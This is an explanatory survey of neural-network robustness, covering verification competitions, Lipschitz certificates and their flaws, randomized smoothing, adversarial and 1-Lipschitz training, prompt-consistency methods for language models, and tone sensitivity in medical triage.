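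VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for verification tools. In each task, a tool is given a network and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

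The tasks also covered aircraft controllers and power grids. The table shows the winner's results on five sets of image tasks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
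| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. The VGG16 tasks ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved every one. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle more than a third of their tasks within 100 seconds each, even though no pixel value could change by more than 1/255. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes it harder to bound than ReLU.

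The 61.5% that α,β-CROWN proved for the transformers is not an estimate for ordinary images, because the organisers of the task set had removed images that a simple method could certify and images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. On a broader test of 60,000 tasks, from six networks trained to be easier to certify, α,β-CROWN left 5% unresolved after 1,000 seconds per task. For one of the six networks, the figure was 14%.

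Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even the winner did so once, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools, because it contains few known counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

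### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Formal verification must be repeated for each input, whereas an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant needs to be computed only once. After that, a single run of the network on any input gives the margin, which is combined with the bound to give a certificate.

The bound that takes the least computation multiplies the layers' constants. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a refinement that bounds how fast the gap between two scores can change, rather than how fast the whole list of scores can. The refinement multiplies the constants of every layer except the last by the length of the difference between the two scores' weight rows in the last layer. For the toy network, this gives 1.41 × 3.62 × 3.16 = 16.2. Dividing the margin of 13 by 16.2 gives a radius of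 0.80 instead of 0.74, while the true distance is 1.

The product can still be too large because it treats each layer separately. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and stretches changes by √2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and can also stretch changes by √2, so the product is 2.

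A semidefinite program can avoid this by treating the layers together. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input, and by no more. Suppose x changes by Δ, and the two units' outputs change by p and q. Then p(Δ − p) and q(−Δ − q) cannot be negative. The output changes by p + q, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(p + q)² = Δ² − 2p(Δ − p) − 2q(−Δ − q) − (Δ − p + q)²

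Every term subtracted on the right is zero or positive, so the output never changes by more than Δ, and the bound is 1. For a whole network, a semidefinite program searches for a proof of this form with the smallest constant. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of units, so the method becomes slow for large networks. The review by Luo and colleagues lists convex relaxations, which include semidefinite programs, and relaxed integer programs among the main ways to estimate the constant.

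Local bounds use the fact that a network may be much less steep near a given input than elsewhere, but they have to be recalculated for each new input. Suppose the margin at an input is 2. Within a distance of 5, the margin can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, but farther away it can fall by up to 101 per unit. The global constant of 101 certifies a radius of only 0.02, while the local constant of 1 certifies a radius of 2. If the margin were 8, the local constant could certify a radius of only 5, because it does not apply beyond that distance.

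All these bounds must be at least as high as the true value. If the margin is 2 and can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, the certified radius is 0.2. An estimate of 5 would give a radius of 0.4, but the decision might change between 0.2 and 0.4. A constant that is too high, as layer products usually are, makes the radius too small, but the guarantee still holds. Measuring the slope at sample points gives only a lower bound, because the steepest point may lie between them.

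Even a single layer's constant has to be computed carefully. The usual algorithm, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a random starting list by the weights and measures how much the layer stretches it. For a layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, the true constant is 2. Starting from (1, 1), the method gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997, which are all too low. If it starts from (0, 1), it gives 1 at every step. Gram iteration instead multiplies the table of weights by itself and approaches the true constant from above, so it is safe to stop at any point. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001.

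### A certifier that approved fragile images

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that used the power method. To exploit one of them, they trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which left the network's decisions and true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged.

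The certifier nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of up to 1.58 in l2 distance. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. In each round, the program divided a vector by its length plus 0.000000001. With very small weights, the length was smaller than the added number, so the vector shrank in every round and the estimated constant came out far too low. Someone could use the flaw to publish a fragile network that appeared to be certified as robust.

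The second flaw made the certifier approve any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. The third was a rounding error that gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and had a computer check the proof that its code is sound. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the flawed certifier, so the flaws made almost no difference for this untampered network. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

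The proof leaves a small gap because it assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes how to exploit this by adding constants of a million inside an MNIST network. Near a million, the usual 32-bit format can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.06, so small differences disappear. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, but the verified certifier approved images that had differently classified neighbours within the certified distance. In naturally trained networks, the rounding errors were very small.

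### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing requires no information about a network's weights or layers, so it also works for networks that are too large or complex for the other methods. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise drawn from a bell curve to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to the new classifier defined by this vote, not to the original network.

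Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so

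R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning answer from the rest. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the input, or 1.16. Moving the input that distance straight towards the boundary puts half the copies on each side, which is a tie. For any other arrangement with the same probabilities, the winner's share falls no faster.

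The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a real network. Instead, the program estimates a cautious lower limit for p₁ from a sample of votes. The table shows this limit and the radius when every vote goes to the same answer, the noise is 0.5, and the chance of setting the limit too high is at most one in 1,000.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p₁ | Certified radius |
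|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of copies a thousandfold makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. If one run of the network takes 10 milliseconds, 10,000 copies run one after another take 100 seconds, although a graphics processor can run many at once. Brau and colleagues name this computing time and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks. The network must also recognise very noisy inputs, or the winning answer will not get enough votes.

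A radius of 1.16 is also too small to cover an invisible one-step change to every value of a 224 by 224 photograph, because that change has a length of about 1.5.

### Certificates for text

Unlike an image, a text has only a limited number of variants within a few edits. For a message of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, there are about 28,000 ways to insert, delete or replace one character. Running a classifier on all of them proves whether it is robust to any single edit of that message. Two edits give about 400 million combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical as the number of edits grows.

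A Lipschitz constant measured in edits makes this search unnecessary. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most 1.2 and the margin is 3, two edits cannot change the decision, but three might. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this approach to certify their news classifier.

Voting also works for text if the program deletes words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each word with a probability of 90%. If someone replaces one word, the replacement appears in only 10% of the copies, so it can change at most 10% of the votes. Three replacements can affect at most

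1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

of the copies. If the winner started with 80% of the votes, it still has at least 52.9%, so the decision is safe. Four replacements could affect 34.4%, which might be enough to change it. The drawback is that the classifier has to work from a tenth of the words. The calculation also covers only replacements, since inserted or deleted words need a separate analysis.

VNN-COMP's text tasks, called safeNLP, define small changes to a sentence without counting edits. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. In some sentences the user asks for medical advice, and in others the user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated typos and rewordings, then drew the smallest box containing them all in the 30-dimensional space. The verifier had to prove that the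 classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and possibly no sentence produces it. A proof applies only inside the box, and a new rewording may fall outside it.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certified decision can be wrong. Tobler and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 network's decisions on 46.12% of the test images at a distance of 0.141, but only 35.95% of the images had decisions that were both certified and correct. About 22% of the certified decisions were therefore wrong, compared with 42% of all the network's decisions. For their MNIST network, under 0.4% of certified decisions were wrong.

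A certificate also gives no information about changes larger than its radius. The decision might flip just outside the radius or stay the same much farther away.

Even harmless changes can exceed the certified distance. Adding 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, would look to most people like a slight brightening of the same picture. It moves the image an l2 distance of 5.5, almost five times the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example.

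One remedy is to define the region by the change itself. A set of indoor-robot tasks in VNN-COMP tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of the 100 tasks and found counterexamples for six, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 64 of those 72 tasks, but the proofs cover only the distortions that the second network can produce.

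## How networks are made less sensitive, and what it costs

A certificate measures a network's stability without improving it. If the certified distance is too short to be useful, developers have to train a different network. For images, the two main methods are adversarial training, which perturbs the examples the network learns from, and 1-Lipschitz design, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Both usually make the network less accurate on unperturbed images. Language models are harder to constrain, and much of the work on them involves training a model on several phrasings of the same question.

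### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead look for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to every example:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

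Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner maximum is an attack on a network with fixed weights. The outer minimum is training on the images that the attack produces. In practice, the program alternates between the two:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, run projected gradient descent to find a perturbation within ε that makes the loss as high as possible.
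3. Add the perturbations to the images but keep the correct labels.
4. Compute how the loss on the perturbed images depends on each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the new weights have different weak points.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

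In the earlier example with one strong and one faint measurement, an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.1 can make the faint one point to the wrong class on average. Any weight on it then lowers accuracy under attack, so adversarial training sets that weight to zero. This reduces accuracy without an attack from 99.6% to 84%, but an attack then lowers it only to 82%.

Adversarial training needs a strong search for harmful perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large perturbations made with a single gradient step, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but had no robustness to ones found by repeated steps. To check that the repeated search was good enough, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that other gradient searches would not find much higher losses,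 but it can't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when an attack could change each value by up to 8/255. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations were slightly larger than those used in its training.

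Network size also affected how well adversarial training worked. Very small networks trained to classify digits were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave every image the same label. A robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary, because the boundary has to separate the whole regions around the training images rather than just the images themselves.

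### Layers that preserve distance

A 1-Lipschitz network provides a certificate with every decision, because its Lipschitz constant is known before training starts to be at most 1. The usual way to build one is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, since the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

Dividing each table of weights by its spectral norm would achieve this, but it can also shrink differences the network needs to tell classes apart. Suppose a layer doubles differences in one direction and halves them in another. Dividing its weights by 2, their spectral norm, leaves differences in the first direction unchanged and shrinks those in the second to a quarter. After five such layers, differences in the second direction are about a thousandth of their original size. If two classes differ mainly in that direction, their scores become almost equal, and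 the small margin means the certificate covers only tiny input changes.

Orthogonal tables of weights avoid this loss because they preserve every distance. A square table W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the table that leaves every input unchanged. For any two inputs,

‖Wx − Wx′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀ WᵀW (x − x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖²

In two dimensions, an orthogonal weight matrix is a rotation or a reflection. A stack of a hundred such matrices still preserves every distance, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the exact constant for the whole stack.

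The activation functions between the weight matrices can also lose information. For example, ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Some 1-Lipschitz networks instead use the absolute value, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Others sort small groups of numbers by size.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes each weight separately, so the table of weights does not stay orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether the constraint is part of the loss, the network or the training algorithm.

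Methods in the first family add a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between WᵀW and I. Training balances this penalty against classification error, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretches some direction by 1%, the bound for the whole network is 1.01^32, or about 1.4.

Parameterization restricts what the network can learn. In two dimensions, the program could learn a single angle instead of four weights and compute the rotation from it. Every angle gives an orthogonal table, so training can change the angle freely. For larger tables, one method learns an unrestricted table θ and computes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. The program has to repeat this calculation for every layer at every training step, but it can often store the finished tables after training.

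The third approach, manifold optimization, starts with orthogonal tables and changes the training step so that they stay orthogonal. Suppose the current table is

1, 0
0, 1

and an ordinary step would change it to

1.1, −0.1
0.1, 1.1

The new table rotates its input slightly and stretches it by about 10%. Manifold optimization discards the stretch from the step and keeps the rotation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

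### Training for a margin

A network needs large margins as well as a small Lipschitz constant to produce useful certificates. If a 1-Lipschitz network gives the right answer with a margin of 0.001, the certified radius is only 0.0007. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights, as an ordinary network can, so it has to place its decision boundary far from the training images.

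The loss therefore has to reward the margin as well as the right answer. A simple version is

loss = max(0, √2 · ε − margin)

where the margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest other score. For a target radius of 1, the loss reaches zero only when the margin is at least 1.41. Other versions subtract an offset from the correct answer's score before computing the usual loss, so the correct answer has to win by more.

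The distance between images with different labels limits how much margin a network can provide. If two such images are 3 apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 3. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that stops rewarding an image once its margin is large enough, so training can focus on images that still need more. They also report that settings which favour large radii reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

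### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used manifold optimization to train the largest 1-Lipschitz image networks to date, with up to 2 billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer. Each training step rotates the weight matrices only slightly, so a short formula approximates the matrix exponential well. The small approximation errors add up, so the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

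Most image networks combine neighbouring pixels by taking weighted sums, which generally changes the distances between images. Hu and colleagues prove that when this operation works on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges, it preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal tables to mix them with the others.

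The table shows ImageNet results for the 2-billion-parameter design, with a separate network trained for each radius. The last two columns show what each l2 radius means for a 224-by-224-pixel image, which has 150,528 values.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest change to a single value | Values that can all change by one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36 of 255 steps | 1,296 (0.9%) |
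| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 255 of 255 steps | 65,025 (43%) |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images. Neither radius covers turning one black pixel white, because that raises three colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.73.

These results still improve on earlier networks. At radius 1, the best earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%. At radius 36/255, the previous best certified accuracy was 40.7%, from a network trained with extra synthetic images. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 percentage points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. The certificates also depend on the weights being orthogonal in practice. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used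 throughout the process.

### The cost in accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report how accurate the robust network is, but not how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The losses in the table are percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

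| Test | Mean loss | Mean loss, same design only | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 up to 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ up to 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, l∞ up to 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ up to 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |

About half of the models had no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, so Bunzel used a related one. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which understates the loss of accuracy if the larger design would do better in ordinary training. About a quarter of the CIFAR models trained on additional data, which could also hide some of the loss. On CIFAR-100, however, the approximate matches seem to exaggerate the loss, since the mean falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points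 without them.

The loss of accuracy on unperturbed images looks larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary models. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to l∞ perturbations misclassifies 6.4% of unperturbed images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Some of that difference comes from design and training data rather than robustness.

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Two of the 186 models were each 0.4 points more accurate than their matched ordinary network. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss. MixedNUTS, which does this, had the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ test, about 95.2%.

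Robust accuracy is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's certified accuracy, because certified accuracy is a proved minimum, while a stronger attack might lower robust accuracy. The two were also measured for changes of different sizes. The best adversarially trained model classified 62.1% of the images correctly under the ImageNet attack, which could move an image an l2 distance of up to 6.1, while LipNeXt's 22.4% is for a radius of 1.

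### The cost in computing power

A ten-step search makes each training step about nine times as expensive, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computing power would eventually solve the problem for CIFAR-10. To find out, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

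loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, and some of these constants depend on the quality of the synthetic images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and E is the loss that remains.

The formula helped the researchers choose better combinations of network size and data. With the same training compute, one network beat the previous record holder by about one percentage point, though it was less than a third as large. Their best network, trained with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, reached 73.7% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record.

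The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This prediction extrapolates to about a billion times the compute of the largest training run and assumes no improvement in training methods, so it works better as evidence that scaling those methods was impractical than as a forecast of how much compute robustness will require.

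Progress on this test has been slow since then. The CIFAR-10 model with 75.3% robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison has the same network design as the 73.7% model, adjusted after training with a method called MeanSparse. But RobustBench's most recent entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind newer work. For certified accuracy, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data added about 5%. At that rate, each further 5% takes twice as much data as the one before.

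### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data, no training method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their example, one strong feature is right most of the time, and many faint features are almost perfect in combination. An attacker can reverse the faint features but not the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the faint features for high accuracy is vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

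Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that common image collections do not have this structure. In the collections they examined, images of different classes were more than twice the usual attack distance apart. In that case, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Let r be the attack distance, and give each image the score

score(x) = distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat

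The score is an image's distance to the nearest dog minus its distance to the nearest cat, and a positive score means "cat". A cat in the collection is at distance 0 from the nearest cat and more than 2r from the nearest dog, so its score is above 2r. A perturbation of size r can change each distance by at most r, and the score by at most 2r, so the answer stays "cat". The same argument works for dogs. Yang and colleagues concluded that the accuracy loss comes from training methods, which leave networks too steep or make them generalize poorly to new images.

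The two results concern different kinds of data, so both can be correct. The dispute is over which kind real images resemble. Constructing the classifier in the second argument also requires knowing where every cat and dog image lies, while a real network is trained on a limited sample. So a robust and accurate classifier may exist even if no known method can find it.

Human judgements suggest that some of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable at the usual distance of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack and showed the altered versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of these images invalid because too few of the four could still recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw a different class, and the network gave the same answer as they did. A classifier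 that kept the original label for such an image would count as robust, but most people would call it wrong. Recognisable images of another class can therefore lie close to some of the original images, even though Yang and colleagues found that the originals may be far apart from one another.

This explains only part of the shortfall. After removing the 727 invalid images, Bartoldson and colleagues put the network's robust accuracy at 79.5% and average human accuracy at 96.5%. For the human figure, they assumed that people would correctly classify every altered image that the network got right. The figure is also a rough estimate because only three people took part, all from the research team.

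### Smoothness takes more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke gave a mathematical reason why smooth networks may have to be large in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their theorem concerns functions that fit n training examples with d inputs each, including some of the random noise in the labels. If such a function has p parameters, then, apart from constants and slowly growing factors,

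Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

Suppose a network must fit n examples whose inputs have d dimensions and are scaled to a length of about 1. Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 needs about n · d parameters.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. By this formula, a network with 50,000 parameters that fits them would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. Lowering the constant to 1 would take around 150 million parameters. These numbers are only a guide, because the theorem assumes data that vary in all d directions, and real images vary in far fewer.

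The theorem is consistent with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust classification takes larger networks than ordinary classification, and with the view that smooth, accurate classifiers exist but are hard to learn. However, it sets only a minimum size. A network can exceed that minimum and still be steep, since many steep functions fit the same examples.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

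Language models are built from transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified these layers and limited how much each table of weights could stretch its input. Small networks lost little or no accuracy. A simple CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz bound of 15 withstood larger perturbations than an ordinary one with a bound of about 7,600, and both were 45% accurate, which is low.

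But the 145-million-parameter language model was little more than half as accurate as an ordinary model when its bound was held at 10. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let each table stretch its input by a factor of up to 16, which raised the bound to 10^264. The model also needed four times as much training text.

The bound is so high because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. One kind of block contains two tables, each able to magnify a change by up to 16 times, so the block can magnify it by up to 256 times, before a small correction for the function between the tables. The bound for an attention layer also depends on how large its inputs could become, and that limit grows from layer to layer.

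The model seems to stay far from these worst cases. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, none of its activations was larger than 160, while the largest in the ordinary model was 148,480. This suggests the bound is far too high. However, activation size does not measure sensitivity, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep, as sin(1000x) is.

If the margin between two answers is 5, a bound of 10^264 certifies a distance of less than 10^−263, which is too small to cover any real change to a text. To find out how sensitive the model actually is, one would have to change its inputs and observe the answers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

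### Training on many phrasings

Because useful Lipschitz bounds are not yet achievable, researchers have tried to train language models to give consistent answers when a prompt is reworded. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compares the main methods on two Llama and two Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on a range of tasks, each with several human-written prompt templates, and tested on 11 datasets of tasks not used in training.

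The simplest method randomly mixes different phrasings of each task in the training data. Compared with training on one phrasing per task, this raised the average score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but it did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent.

A consistency loss adds a penalty when two phrasings of the same question produce different probabilities. If one phrasing gives "yes" a probability of 70% and another gives it 40%, the model can remove the penalty by giving "yes" 55% for both. The model can also remove the penalty by giving the same wrong answer to both, so the usual loss is still needed to reward correct answers. This method gave the best results on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. Sadrieh found that the resulting consistency did not carry over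 to new tasks.

A contrastive loss works on the model's internal representations. It pulls the representations of two phrasings of the same question together and pushes those of different questions apart. It was steadier than the consistency loss, but in every case at least one simple way of mixing phrasings did as well or better.

Sadrieh's own method starts from the gradients. Each phrasing of a question produces its own set of suggested changes to the weights. In the smaller Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the suggestions cancelled about a fifth of their size. The new method handles each weight as follows:

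1. Discard the weakest suggestions (or, in another version, a random selection).
2. Add up the rest to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the suggestions with the same sign as the total.

Suppose four phrasings give changes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4 to a weight, and the first step discards none of them. Their ordinary average is 0.2. The total is positive, so the new method leaves out −0.4 and averages the other three, which changes the weight by 0.4.

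On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation in scores between phrasings of the same question. Accuracy fell somewhat on the small Llama model but not on the small Qwen model. Training also takes more memory, because the program has to store a separate gradient for every phrasing. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a lighter form of training that adjusts small added tables instead of all the weights. But only the large models were trained with LoRA, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of size.

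The measure of variation leaves out questions that a model never answers correctly, so that a model gets no credit for being wrong every time. But if training makes a model always fail a question it used to get right some of the time, that question drops out of the average, and the model can appear more consistent.

Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the small Llama model trained on mixed phrasings had been especially inconsistent. The version trained with the new method gave the same answer to every phrasing of four of them, but that answer was wrong for at least one of those four. The six questions were chosen because the first model was inconsistent on them, so almost any other model would probably have varied less.

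On average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst phrasing came from templates that helped with some questions and hurt with others, so choosing a better template would not remove most of the variation. Even after training, the difference in average score between the best and worst templates ranged from 34% of the overall average on the larger Llama model to 57% on the smaller one.

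## Medical recommendations that change with irrelevant details

Prompt sensitivity matters more when the question is whether to see a doctor. People with the same symptoms may describe them bluntly, anxiously, or with exaggeration. Triage, or deciding how much care a patient needs, should depend on the symptoms and not on the style of the description. Three studies led by researchers at MIT tested whether language models meet this standard, and the largest also tested physicians.

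### A comparison with physicians

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, started with 1,954 medical cases. They came from posts on a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, computer-generated cancer records with a patient's message attached, exam questions, and short structured case descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways:

- Gender swap turns "28F" into "28M" and changes the pronouns to match.
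- Gender removal uses "patient" and "they".
- Colourful tone adds intensifiers such as "really" and "very".
- Uncertain tone adds hedges such as "I think" and "maybe".

For the gender changes, the researchers left out cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate cancer or any other term on a long list of sex-specific terms. They changed the tone only in the two collections that contain patients' messages. The original and changed versions together made 6,232 scenarios.

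Each scenario had three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test, scan, referral or other medical resource. Five models answered each scenario three times, and the majority answer counted.

Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, which gave 7,356 annotations. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could recognise a case and repeat an earlier answer. The physicians' majority answer to the original version counted as correct for all versions.

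On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%, so both scores are less impressive than they look. The physicians also had an advantage, because each one's vote helped decide the correct answer. For example, if three people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time.

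Rewriting messages in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Physicians scored about 5 points lower on the same kinds of message, but part of that drop probably has nothing to do with tone. The physicians who read the rewritten messages were not the ones whose votes had set the correct answers, so ordinary disagreement between doctors also lowered their scores. The real difference between tone's effect on GPT-4o and on physicians may therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

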